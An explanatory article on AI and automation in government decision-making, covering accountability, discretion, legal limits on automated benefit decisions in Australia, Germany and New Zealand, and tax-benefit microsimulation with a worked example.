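# Limits on AI in government: advice, enforcement and public accountability

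## Public decisions, automation and accountability: the basic concepts

Governments decide millions of individual cases a year, such as who receives a benefit, how much tax a household owes and whether a driver pays a fine. They have used computers in this work since the 1960s, at first mainly to store records and print letters. Software in public agencies now forecasts the effects of policies and recommends decisions about people. It also makes some of those decisions outright and, in a few fields, collects the penalty. Scholars and officials often call all of this "AI in government", although much of it is ordinary calculation.

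### Decisions, rules and discretion

A public body makes an administrative decision when it uses its legal powers to rule on the rights or duties of a particular person or company. Examples include granting a building permit and refusing a disability benefit. Passing the statute that created the benefit is not an administrative decision, because a statute applies to everybody.

In a hypothetical case, a woman claims income support, and her income is below the statutory limit. The statute also requires claimants to attend an interview every month, but allows the agency to excuse an absence for good reason. She misses the March interview because she is in hospital, and the agency refuses her claim.

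The income limit is a fixed rule, so once the agency knows her income, only one answer is lawful. The Dutch public-administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, point out that law like this has an if/then structure, which programmers can easily turn into a decision tree. They contrast it with goal-oriented law, which lists the interests an official must take into account and leaves the official to weigh them.

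The power to excuse an absence is a form of discretion, the freedom the law gives an official to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) cites a 1969 definition by the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, which includes choosing not to act, within the limits of an officer's authority. A police officer who lets a speeding driver go with a warning is using discretion.

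"Good reason" calls for evaluative judgement, which differs slightly from discretion. Someone has to judge whether a hospital stay meets the standard before anyone can choose to excuse the absence. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), which advises the officials who commission Australia's federal bills, treats both discretion and evaluative judgement as typical of decisions that carry more risk when an agency automates them.

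The official who refuses the claim uses delegated power. As Bovens set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), voters in a parliamentary democracy delegate their authority to members of parliament, who pass most of it to ministers, who pass much of theirs to civil servants. The last in this chain is the case officer, who handles or reviews individual cases. In the invented example, parliament wrote the interview requirement and the exception to it, the minister's department issued guidance on what counts as a good reason, and the case officer applied both. The officer must follow the statute and general principles such as equal treatment and proportionality, and must get a superior's signature. The claimant can challenge the decision through an internal objection procedure and finally in court.

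### What accountability requires

Accountability runs along the same chain in the opposite direction. People use the word loosely to mean openness, efficiency or good behaviour, and Bovens complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

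The definition is useful because each part of it can fail separately. Suppose the woman appeals to a tribunal. The agency is the actor (an actor can be an organisation or a single official) and the tribunal is the forum. The agency must appear and give an account. It explains that its records show a missed interview, and it must also justify not accepting her hospital stay as an excuse. The tribunal asks whether anyone read the letter from the hospital. It then finds the refusal unlawful and sets it aside.

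Setting a decision aside counts as a consequence, since Bovens includes a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision. Consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, can often only expose a fault and recommend a remedy, and parliament then has to press the minister. Bovens still requires that some consequence be possible, since otherwise the agency is only supplying information.

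On this definition, a refusal letter that lists reasons is not yet accountability, because nobody has questioned the agency. The same is true of a web page with the eligibility rules or the program's source code. Such openness gives a forum information to examine but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it.

The same refusal can come before several forums, each with its own standard. A court asks whether the decision was lawful. An audit office may ask whether the interview scheme is worth its cost, while members of parliament may ask the minister why the scheme exists. Forums also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an agency's conduct that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. When the agency uses software, the people who designed and supplied it also contribute to its conduct.

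Software can supply much of the explanation. It can retrieve the date of the missed interview, show which rule produced the refusal and record who altered the file. It can also find similar cases for the tribunal and pay the arrears if the woman wins.

A program cannot take the place of the actor who is held to account. It cannot suffer consequences such as a reprimand, a court order or the loss of a post. If the agency rewrites or withdraws the program after an adverse ruling, the agency bears the consequence. Nor can the program justify its decisions. A log may prove that it refused the claim because it found an absence and no recorded excuse, but whoever decided whether to include a field for hospital stays, or their agency, has to defend that choice. A language model could write a fluent defence, but the text would count as a justification only if an official adopted it and answered questions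 on it.

### Four functions for software

The income-support claim also shows how different the jobs are that an agency can give to a computer.

| Function | Meaning | In the income-support example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Working out what would follow from several policy options under stated assumptions, without choosing between them | The ministry estimates how many people would lose support, and what it would save, if interviews were monthly, quarterly or voluntary |
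| Decision support | Software output that an official considers before deciding a case | The screen shows the absence and the hospital letter and suggests refusal; the case officer decides |
| Automated decision | A decision about a person that takes effect without an official judging the case | The program finds an absence with no recorded excuse and sends the refusal |
| Automated enforcement | Software that detects a breach and applies the penalty, debt or loss of payment itself | The woman already receives support; the program registers the absence and stops her payments |

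Scenario analysis is different because no individual's claim is at stake. Automated enforcement is a kind of automated decision in which the software also opens the case and carries out the sanction. Dutch speeding fines are an example. Since 1990, cameras have photographed number plates, police staff have entered the data, and a central collection agency's computers have turned the files into fines and posted them. An official looks at the circumstances only if the driver appeals.

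The line between decision support and automated decision is harder to enforce, because an agency can cross it without changing anyone's job description. Bovens and Zouridis describe this happening in the Dutch student-grants office. By the early 1980s, its officers were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Although this still counted as decision support, it was already close to automated decision.

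The distinction matters in law. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel says that a system that itself makes an administrative decision needs express legislative authority. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, the management scholar Santoro (2026) argues that some newer systems fit neither description well. Software that continuously adjusts traffic signals or allocates city services never presents an official with an individual case, and he regards it as a form of delegated authority. His most detailed example, a city platform that gradually steers investment towards already successful neighbourhoods, is hypothetical.

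### Three kinds of software

Each of the four functions can run on quite different technologies. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides public-sector systems into five classes, which reduce to three for most purposes.

Some software follows rules that people wrote by hand. For example, a programmer reads the statute for a public benefit and types in the income limit. The platforms that check eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California work this way.

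A statistical model derives its rule from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses a logistic regression, a formula that weights each known fact about a case to estimate a probability, fitted to old child-welfare records. Experts can interpret the weights in that formula but not those in more complex models, such as deep neural networks, so they have to test how those models behave.

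Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from vast quantities of text to continue a passage plausibly, and an agency then adapts them to its own task. An outside company usually trains them, which limits what the agency can inspect. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on such models, wrongly suggested that business owners could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of a decision is not guaranteed to reflect the decision's real basis. Developers can also connect these models to other programs so that the models carry out a series of steps by themselves. Rystrøm and colleagues treat such "agentic" systems as a separate category and describe their use in government as still at an early stage.

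Much of the harm on record came from simple rule-based software rather than the most opaque technology. When the American eligibility platforms failed, the cause was typically a wrongly coded rule or code that distorted the policy, not statistical learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, raising welfare debts against people by averaging their annual income. But *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) also lists COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts have used in sentencing, among the widely cited failures.

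Hand-written rules can also do harm even when the code is correct. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a program that rejects anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may include women on maternity leave. Such rules can also be hard to read. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) looked at the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax in *Automated Discretion*. Both systems do plain calculation, but their programs had been added to over many years, and even the agencies' IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

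Researchers also mix up these kinds of software. Of the 91 influential papers that Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed, 31% opened with one type of system but studied another, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. Evidence about a risk score therefore may not apply to a benefits calculator or a chatbot.

### From the front desk to the design office

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that the daily choices of front-line staff, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, determine what public policy is in practice. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that when agencies adopt computers, discretion over those choices moves from the staff who meet the public to the people who design the system.

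Bovens and Zouridis's main case was again the student-grants office. Its officers once knew many applicants personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. If the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he could decide that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Mechanisation began in the mid-1960s, and each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. A 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail. After that, clerks typed in forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Later, students entered the data themselves and the clerks' jobs began to disappear. Bovens and Zouridis call the end state a system-level bureaucracy.

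Once software had replaced the officers, someone still had to decide what a vague term in the statute would mean in code and which other agencies' databases the program would use. In the student-grants system, the designers built in a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. The designers' power differed from the officers' because each of their choices applied to every student at once, rather than to one student, and so resembled lawmaking. Bovens and Zouridis therefore saw the problem as one of political control, since parliament had never openly debated the change and it was unclear to whom the designers answered.

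When Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject in 2020, they found the process further along. Computers decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that came in each year. Data analysts, who search the records for patterns of fraud or error, had gained wide latitude. Formal authority remained with ministers and senior managers, who still had to approve each new application. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, restates the argument and emphasizes that a front-line official could soften a rule for one person, but an agency can soften a coded rule only by redesigning the system.

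Researchers disagree about how complete the shift is. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process routine cases under detailed law, and left out work such as teaching and nursing. In a 2007 Dutch study, discussed by both Zouridis and colleagues and Goldsmith and Yang, Jorna and Wagenaar found that front-line staff still had room for interpretation after computerisation. The system recorded their decisions but not how much judgement had gone into them, so discretion had been hidden more than moved. Goldsmith and Yang think AI redistributes discretion among staff, managers and citizens, and may enlarge it in complex cases. In the income-support example, the choice about hospital stays may lie with whoever designed the absence field, or with a clerk who has learned which code to enter.

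### The dispute

One position is that AI in public administration should help officials compare options and think through individual cases, but should not enforce compliance by itself or hide how a decision was made.

The main opposing position starts from the premise that appropriately designed automation can improve the quality and efficiency of public services. *Automated Decision-making* (2025), guidance from Australia's federal complaints body, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, includes the same premise. Defenders of the opposing position would also extend automation to enforcement, and would control errors through design, testing and appeal without reserving whole functions for people.

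## Deciding whether a system may advise, decide or enforce

An agency needs to settle what a system may do before choosing the technology or planning the checks on it. People who want software only to advise usually combine several arguments of quite different strength. Some justify having a person decide every case, while others justify only better testing or a named official who answers for the system as a whole.

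### Arguments for stopping at advice

Legislators write rules in advance, so the rules suit some people's circumstances badly. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), a statement by a New Zealand disability organisation, describes a man who spent about a year trying to stop the Ministry of Social Development, which runs the country's benefits, from sending automated notices about work opportunities to his wife, who has young-onset dementia. Ricardo Menéndez March (2026), a spokesperson for New Zealand's Green Party, argued that a computer cannot see "whether the rules even fit the situation in front of it". An official might notice when they don't, but a program only compares the facts it holds with the conditions its designers thought of.

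This is right about programs that follow written rules, but it matters only where the law gives an official discretion. If a claimant's income is above the statutory limit, a sympathetic case officer has to refuse her too. Where the rule is fixed but the facts are unusual, software can pass the case to staff. Section 24 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires something like this. An authority that uses automated systems must consider relevant facts that a person supplies, even if the automated process would not have picked them up. The duty protects people only if the form has room for those facts and somebody reads them. Having staff involved does not guarantee help either. In the dementia case, employees agreed with the husband that the system was hard to interrupt, but this does not seem to have helped him much.

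Because a state can stop a person's income or take money from her wages without her consent, many people think that whoever uses this coercive power must be someone others can question and remove. This follows from Bovens's definition of accountability, though the definition does not require that person to have handled each case. Section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Social Security Act 1998* lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, suggests that a fully automated process with little human oversight might breach that condition.

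One official can therefore answer for a million decisions by defending the rule and the testing behind them, but she cannot explain why a particular claimant was found to have no good excuse for missing an interview, because nobody at the agency considered it. This hardly matters for a tax refund. When a payment stops, however, nobody judges the claimant's case until after the money has gone. The coercion argument supports human judgement before a penalty takes effect, but gives much weaker support to a general ban on automated decisions.

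To illustrate the risk of repeated error, suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims with a 1% chance of a mistake. If officials make their mistakes independently, they will get about 1,000 claims wrong, and rarely over 60 more or fewer than that. If a program decides the claims and the 1% is the chance that it contains a fault affecting all of them, the expected number of wrong decisions is still 1,000, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000. Real systems fall between these extremes, since most faults affect only some claimants, and officials who share the same training and guidance also repeat each other's mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the standard example of a repeated fault.

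Repetition also has an advantage, because an agency that finds a fault in its code can correct it for everybody and list the people affected. No such list exists for the scattered mistakes of several hundred officials. The argument about repetition therefore supports testing, starting small and taking particular care where the harm is permanent. It also applies to advice. In the Dutch student-grants office, officers pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, so a faulty proposal would have been repeated almost as reliably as a faulty decision.

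Some decisions require officials to weigh things that have no common measure. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), for example, funds "reasonable and necessary" supports for people with permanent and significant disabilities. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency that runs the scheme must consider value for money, what families can do themselves, the sustainability of the scheme, fairness between participants, and the risk of harm to family relationships if it does not fund a support. No calculation can establish how many hours of paid care are justified by the strain on a mother.

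A parliament could still settle these trade-offs by adopting a formula, which software could then apply without adding any value judgement. Defenders of automation can also argue that officials already make the trade-offs case by case without publishing their weights, and that a published formula gives critics something definite to challenge. The objection is therefore to letting a supplier set the weights or a statistical model derive them from past decisions. It applies to automation itself only where parliament has deliberately left the weighing to officials, because code with fixed weights would then override parliament's choice.

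In *The Automated Administrative State*, the American law professors Calo and Citron (2021) argue that legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond quickly to new conditions. An agency that hands its decisions to software it cannot explain or easily change gives up both qualities, and with them much of the reason for trusting it with that power. Calo and Citron point to American lawsuits over disability benefits and travel rights, which exposed results that made no sense. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, summarises the procedural losses they describe, including unexplained sanctions, policy that changes when someone updates a model rather than after public consultation, and records with too little detail for a court to examine.

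Whether automation erodes an agency's expertise depends on the system. An office that pays a flat heating grant to everyone on a list loses no expertise by automating the payment, but a risk score that nobody in the agency understands can erode its expertise even if the score is formally only advice. By Calo and Citron's reasoning, then, whether an agency understands a tool is a separate question from whether the tool advises or decides. They want agencies to adopt software only where it strengthens the qualities that justify the agencies' power.

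Abiri adds that accuracy does not make an authority legitimate. He considers an authority legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe it has the right to decide. He relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities explain them. Abiri proposes published rules, plain letters giving reasons and an impartial review. An agency could provide all of these and still let a computer make the first decision.

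### The case for automated decisions

The opposing case starts with how inconsistently officials decide. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected evidence of variation between judgements that ought to agree. In one American study of randomly assigned asylum cases, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, so the outcome depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

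Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish this scatter, which they call noise, from bias, an average error in one direction. If one measures error by squaring each mistake and taking the mean, the two simply add up:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A rule-based program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, so it has no noise, though it can still be badly biased. Measured by mean squared error, it beats officials if its squared bias is smaller than the sum of their squared bias and squared noise. The program doesn't have to be perfect to meet this standard, and officials may well do worse than it does. The Dutch officers who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew were both noisy and biased.

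*Noise* draws evidence from decisions that require a great deal of judgement, such as asylum, criminal sentencing and insurance pricing. When the question is whether an income exceeds a limit, there is one right answer and officials' errors are mostly slips. The noise argument for automation is therefore strongest where the law gives officials the most freedom, which is also where an automated decision is hardest to defend. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also recommend ways of making human judgement more consistent, such as assessing separate aspects of a case independently before forming an overall view, and decision support can help officials do this.

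Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that American administrative law leaves room for agencies to use machine learning, in which a system derives its rule from past data, even to decide cases. People still set the policy, because someone has to state the system's goal in mathematical form before it can work. When courts apply the constitutional right to due process to benefits, they also weigh the individual's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government. A system that makes fewer errors than officials do can do well on that test. The comparison with real officials is fair, and critics often skip it. But average accuracy does little for a person whose case was decided wrongly, and stating the goal in mathematical form raises the problem of choosing weights again.

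Delay does harm too. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) criticise the influx of automated "solutions" into American agencies, but accept that accumulated procedures can keep people from getting help in time and that agencies also lose legitimacy when they fail to act.

New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment shows how much work it can take to decide every case by hand. The payment has over 900,000 recipients, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025). The ministry estimated that granting the payments without automation would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. With a five-day week and an eight-hour day, that is roughly 13 minutes a case, which leaves little time for individual judgement. Those staff would also have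 to leave other work, such as helping people find jobs. The ministry added that automatic payment could spare some people, such as young Māori mothers, the stress and stigma they report when they apply in person. It was arguing for wider powers to automate, so its estimates deserve some caution, but granting this many payments by hand would take a lot of staff time even if the exact figure is off.

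### Whether automatic grants differ from automatic refusals

The Winter Energy Payment is an easy case partly because the computer gives people money. A wrongful grant costs the treasury a small sum. A wrongful refusal can leave a household unable to pay its rent, and the people least able to absorb the loss are often least able to appeal. Approvals also need less explanation, since few people ask why they received what they applied for. These differences support letting the program approve claims but never refuse them. It grants a claim that meets every condition and sends any other to an official.

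Decisions in an applicant's favour can still cause harm. A benefit granted at too low a rate is a partial refusal, which the recipient may never notice. A benefit granted by mistake can become a debt when the agency discovers the error. A building permit favours the applicant but may harm the neighbours. Automating the easy approvals also creates two queues, and people with irregular incomes or unusual families wait in the slower one. If the agency then cuts staff, that queue will get longer.

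The agency can manage some of this by telling recipients how it calculated the amount and by declining to recover money that it paid out through its own error. The case for treating grants more leniently still holds, provided that "grant" means the full amount claimed and nobody else loses by it.

Governments do not always follow this logic. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) describes how the ministry has used automation since 1 July 2026 to review benefits for people who care for orphans and other children without parental support. The system continues the benefit if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer does not respond by the deadline.

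The Ministry of Social Development requires a human check in some reviews before it continues a benefit, but not before it suspends one because the claimant hasn't responded. According to its *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026), staff must check certain claimants who have declared no change for three years before the ministry decides to continue their payments, apparently because some may have failed to report something. The ministry could argue that it gives at least 20 working days' notice of a suspension where practicable, and that a claimant usually has eight more weeks to respond before it cancels the benefit. Even so, a carer who never saw the letter would lose the money before speaking to anyone.

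Time limits can produce refusals without any software. Under the 2026 changes to the NDIS, a participant can ask for an early reassessment of her support. If the agency has not decided within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explains that she can then seek a review instead of applying again. This protects her from waiting indefinitely, but the agency's delay still counts against her until somebody looks at the request.

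### Where the law draws the line

A legislature that wants to limit automated decisions needs to know whether a computer's output counts as a decision. The leading Australian case is Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018). A tax officer entered details into a template system, which produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including the interest charge. Pintarich paid, but the office later maintained that nobody had decided to waive the rest of the interest.

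The Full Court of the Federal Court ruled for the office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and that the letter was only the outward act. Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that agencies were beginning to make complex decisions without human thought and that the legal idea of a decision could not remain fixed.

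On the majority's view, an agency can disown a computer-generated letter even if somebody has relied on it. The same reasoning could prevent a claimant from appealing against a computer's refusal, because the refusal might not count as a decision. Parliaments can solve this problem by legislating that the computer's output counts as an official's decision. This is one reason Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that automated decisions need express authority in statute.

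The best-known limit is section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. It allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is an authority's limited freedom, in areas such as marking examinations, to apply a vague legal standard without a court fully substituting its own view.

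German courts review most vague terms in full, so a standard like "good reason" may require careful judgement and still fall outside the margin of assessment. In that case, section 35a would not by itself stop a legislature from authorising automation. The section also does not distinguish grants from refusals. It does not govern most German tax and benefit decisions, which separate codes allow to be fully automated unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The EU's data protection regulation adds a rule on solely automated decisions. Section 35a is clear, but it protects people mainly where the legislature has already given officials a choice.

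New Zealand instead chose a general permission to automate decisions. Its parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency at the end of May 2026, without public submissions, and it became law on 4 June. Louise Upston, the minister responsible, promised in a New Zealand Government (2026) statement that the ministry would automate decisions that "are straightforward and do not require discretion". She said the system would not replace human judgement where judgement was appropriate, and that people could still challenge the results.

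The legal power is much wider than the promise. The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced by the government, let the ministry approve an automated system to "make any decision" under any legislation it administers. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) quoted the same power when it reported that the bill had passed. Earlier law limited automation to listed matters. Clause 36 repealed that list without excluding discretionary or adverse decisions.

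The main safeguard is a written standard that the ministry must follow. The bill requires the standard to cover topics such as bias and human oversight, and the ministry must consult the Human Rights Commission and the Privacy Commissioner on it. The version that the Ministry of Social Development (2022) released four years earlier already required a person to review any challenged automated decision. Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* reported that the ministry also says it should not automate decisions requiring discretion. But the ministry approves the standard itself. CCS Disability Action objects that "straightforward" has no fixed meaning and that the ministry can rewrite the standard without going back to parliament. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but, according to the ministry, "remains concerned" about the general power.

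The minister's assurance is more accurate about the decisions the ministry planned to automate first, but only because the bill changed the rules for those decisions. In 2025 the Ministry of Social Development acknowledged that it already used automation in processes that involved discretionary decisions. These were regular benefit reviews, medical reviews and the review when a claimant's child finishes school. The bill turned much of that discretion into duties. For example, the ministry could previously choose to keep paying for an 18-year-old who was still at school and not financially independent. Now it must drop the child from the benefit unless the caregiver confirms those facts and the ministry accepts them.

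In the same way, the ministry must suspend a health-related benefit if the claimant does not supply new medical evidence in time. An official can extend the deadline for "a good and sufficient reason", but usually only if the claimant gets in touch before it passes. The drafters made special provision for people in hospital or residential care, but not for someone at home who is too depressed to open the post. The suspension involves no discretion, as the minister promised, because officials consider the claimant's circumstances only when she asks for an extension, which she may be unable to do.

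The ministry's disclosure statement shows how easily such a change can look minor. In response to a standard question, the ministry said the bill did not create or amend a power to determine people's rights with significant effect, perhaps reasoning that it could already suspend benefits. Elsewhere in the statement, it accepted that suspending or cancelling benefits when people do not respond may cause them to lose income.

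Australia's NDIS bill went further. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the bill would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which the explanatory memorandum defined to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Section 35a does not let computers exercise discretion, and a state of mind is close to what the majority in Pintarich found missing from the letter. Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, called this level of automation particularly concerning where basic rights are at stake and warned that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review.

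Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and it became law with royal assent the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The department's summary of the Senate's amendments mentions none on automation. However, the definition that iTnews quoted comes from the memorandum to the bill, and the House of Representatives had also amended the bill in July. The Senate did require the agency to tell participants that a debt exists and why, give them 28 days to respond, and then explain how and why it decided to recover the money. The government has also asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies. Senators have tried to let assessors override an aged care tool that sets people's funding level.

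### Four questions for choosing a function

The New Zealand example shows why discretion alone is a poor test. A government can pass it by removing the discretion, which leaves the person affected no better off. Three further questions cover most of the concerns that remain after the arguments above: whether the outcome is adverse, whether the agency can reverse it, and whether anyone disputes the facts.

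If the law gives real discretion or requires evaluative judgement, software should only advise. If it does neither, a program can safely grant what people ask for. The program should make an adverse decision only if the agency can undo it quickly and completely, and the person has confirmed the facts or had a fair chance to correct them. Otherwise, an official should judge the case before the decision takes effect. Automated enforcement must meet the same conditions, and an objection must stop the collection of money until someone has dealt with it.

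| Question | Bus pass renewal | Disability budget | Benefit sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there discretion? | No, age and address settle it | Yes, officials weigh needs, cost and family support | Usually, since the claimant may have a good reason |
| Is the outcome adverse? | No, if the pass is renewed | Often in part, if the agency funds less than the person needs | Yes |
| Can the agency reverse it? | Yes, by issuing a new card | Only partly, since nobody can supply last month's missed care | Arrears can be paid, but an eviction may be final |
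| Are the facts disputed? | Rarely | Often, especially what the person can do unaided | Often, such as whether a letter arrived |
| Highest suitable function | Automated decision to renew | Decision support | Decision support, with an official deciding before payment stops |

The bus pass, a hypothetical scheme for older residents, is slightly more complicated than the table suggests. If the council's records show that the holder has moved away or died, refusing to renew is an adverse outcome based on a record that may be wrong. The program should write to the holder and pass the file to an official if she objects. The council can still automate nearly all renewals and keep officials available for the few it is about to refuse.

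For the disability budget, software can collect the assessments, check the arithmetic and show what similar participants receive. Showing officials these comparisons may reduce unwanted differences between their decisions. Parliament could remove the need for discretion by replacing the whole exercise with a points formula. The outcome would still be partly irreversible and the facts contested, so an official should confirm any cut before it takes effect.

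The test is most expensive to apply to sanctions. In the income-support case, a program can detect the missed interview, ask for an explanation and extend the deadline, but it should not stop the payment. A person has to review the case of every claimant who doesn't reply, including many who have simply found work and lost interest. This is expensive for an agency with thousands of such cases, and during the reviews it will pay some people who are no longer entitled. It can shorten the list by checking employment records and trying a second way of reaching people. The remaining cases are likely to include claimants who are ill, in crisis or without a fixed address, and a quick automatic suspension would harm them most.

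## Using models to compare policy options

Requiring an official to judge every sanction costs money, and a ministry can use a model to estimate how much before adopting the requirement. It can also estimate the effects of reducing or abolishing the sanction. Few critics of automated decisions object to such scenario analysis. But a minister can still present a political choice as if the software had determined it, and officials can trust a forecast more than its assumptions justify.

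### How microsimulation works

Analysts usually assess tax and benefit reforms with microsimulation, a model that applies the rules to a sample of households. They start with a survey or tax records, which give each household's earnings, rent, number of children and so on. They give each household a weight, so that one family in the sample might represent 1,000 similar families in the country. The model calculates each household's taxes and benefits under the current rules (the baseline) and under the reformed rules. Analysts then multiply each household's difference by its weight and add up the results to estimate the effect on the budget. Sorting households by income or family size shows who gains and who loses.

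In UKRI's *Child-poverty research informs major policy change*, Tom Waters of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, calls its model "essentially a very fancy calculator". The simplest version of such a microsimulation is static, so it assumes that everybody goes on working and claiming benefits exactly as before. Economists can relax this assumption with elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to a change, such as the percentage by which they work more when their take-home pay rises by 1%. They can also build a life-cycle model, which simulates people's decisions about work over many years. Two competent teams could give a minister different answers about the same reform, depending on which approach they use. *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland* (2025) compares these approaches and suggests that a life-cycle model would predict a larger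 effect on employment than a microsimulation with elasticities, because it covers more of the ways a reform can influence people.

### A worked reform

Suppose a weekly benefit of 200 falls by 50% of whatever a household earns above 50. The ministry proposes to raise this withdrawal rate to 60%. There are 2,000 households in three groups.

| Weekly earnings | Households | Benefit at 50% | Benefit at 60% | Saving for the group |
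|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 150 | 500 | 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 150 | 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 140 | 500 × 10 = 5,000 |
| 300 | 500 | 200 − 0.5 × 250 = 75 | 200 − 0.6 × 250 = 50 | 500 × 25 = 12,500 |
| Total weekly cost | | 312,500 | 295,000 | 17,500 |

The static estimate is that the reform saves 17,500 a week. However, a household that earns an extra 100 now keeps 40 of it instead of 50, so some people may choose to work less. If every household in the last group cuts its earnings from 300 to 250, its benefit becomes 200 − 0.6 × 200 = 80, which is 5 more than before the reform. The group then costs the ministry an extra 2,500 a week instead of saving 12,500, and the total saving falls to 5,000 − 2,500 = 2,500. If these households each earned less than about 242, the reform would cost more than the current rules.

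The response could also go the other way. These households have lost 25 a week, and some might work more to make up for it. If each of them earned 320, the saving would rise to 23,500. An analyst needs evidence about how people have reacted to similar changes, and even good evidence usually leaves a range of possible savings.

Somebody still has to decide whether the saving justifies taking 10 a week from a household that lives on 300 in earnings and benefit combined. Cutting the basic benefit by 8.75 for all 2,000 households would also save 17,500 without changing the withdrawal rate, but half of those households have no other income. The model can show the losses under both options. An official or minister who can be asked to defend the answer should decide which option is fairer and whether the ministry should be saving this money at all.

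### Real models and their forecasts

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) maintains EUROMOD, a model that covers the tax and benefit systems of the whole European Union. JRC's *Taxation and social policy for households* describes it as a way to calculate how policies affect poverty and inequality so that countries can be compared. The JRC also runs a separate model, EUROLAB, for effects on employment.

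*Reducing AROPE in the EU* (2026) used EUROMOD to simulate a combination of higher minimum incomes, higher minimum wages and more employment. The main package would reduce the number of people at risk of poverty or social exclusion (AROPE) by 18.5 million by 2030, against an EU target of 15 million. Its effect was about a quarter smaller than officials would get by simulating the three measures separately and adding the results, mainly because higher wages and employment also raise the income below which people count as at risk of poverty.

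OpenFisca is open-source software for calculating taxes and benefits. It is an example of rules as code, which means legal rules written so that a computer can execute them. *From Paris* describes how LexImpact, a small team in the French National Assembly, used OpenFisca to build a simulator. Members of parliament had sometimes waited weeks for the government to cost an amendment, which was too long for a budget debate. With the simulator, they can now compare current law, the government's proposal and their own amendment side by side, both for invented "test households" and for the whole population.

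PolicyEngine is a similar open-source tool. British officials and think tanks across the political spectrum use it, according to *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation* by the Nuffield Foundation, which funds the tool.

In *Effets budgétaires et redistributifs des mesures socio-fiscales 2026*, Duchesne, Garbinti and Josseran (2026) used a model built on OpenFisca to analyse the French budget for 2026 for the Institut des politiques publiques, a Paris research institute. They found that only 14% of households gained or lost at least €5 a month, with 10% gaining and 4% losing. The richest 1% lost an average of 0.8% of their standard of living, about €125 a month.

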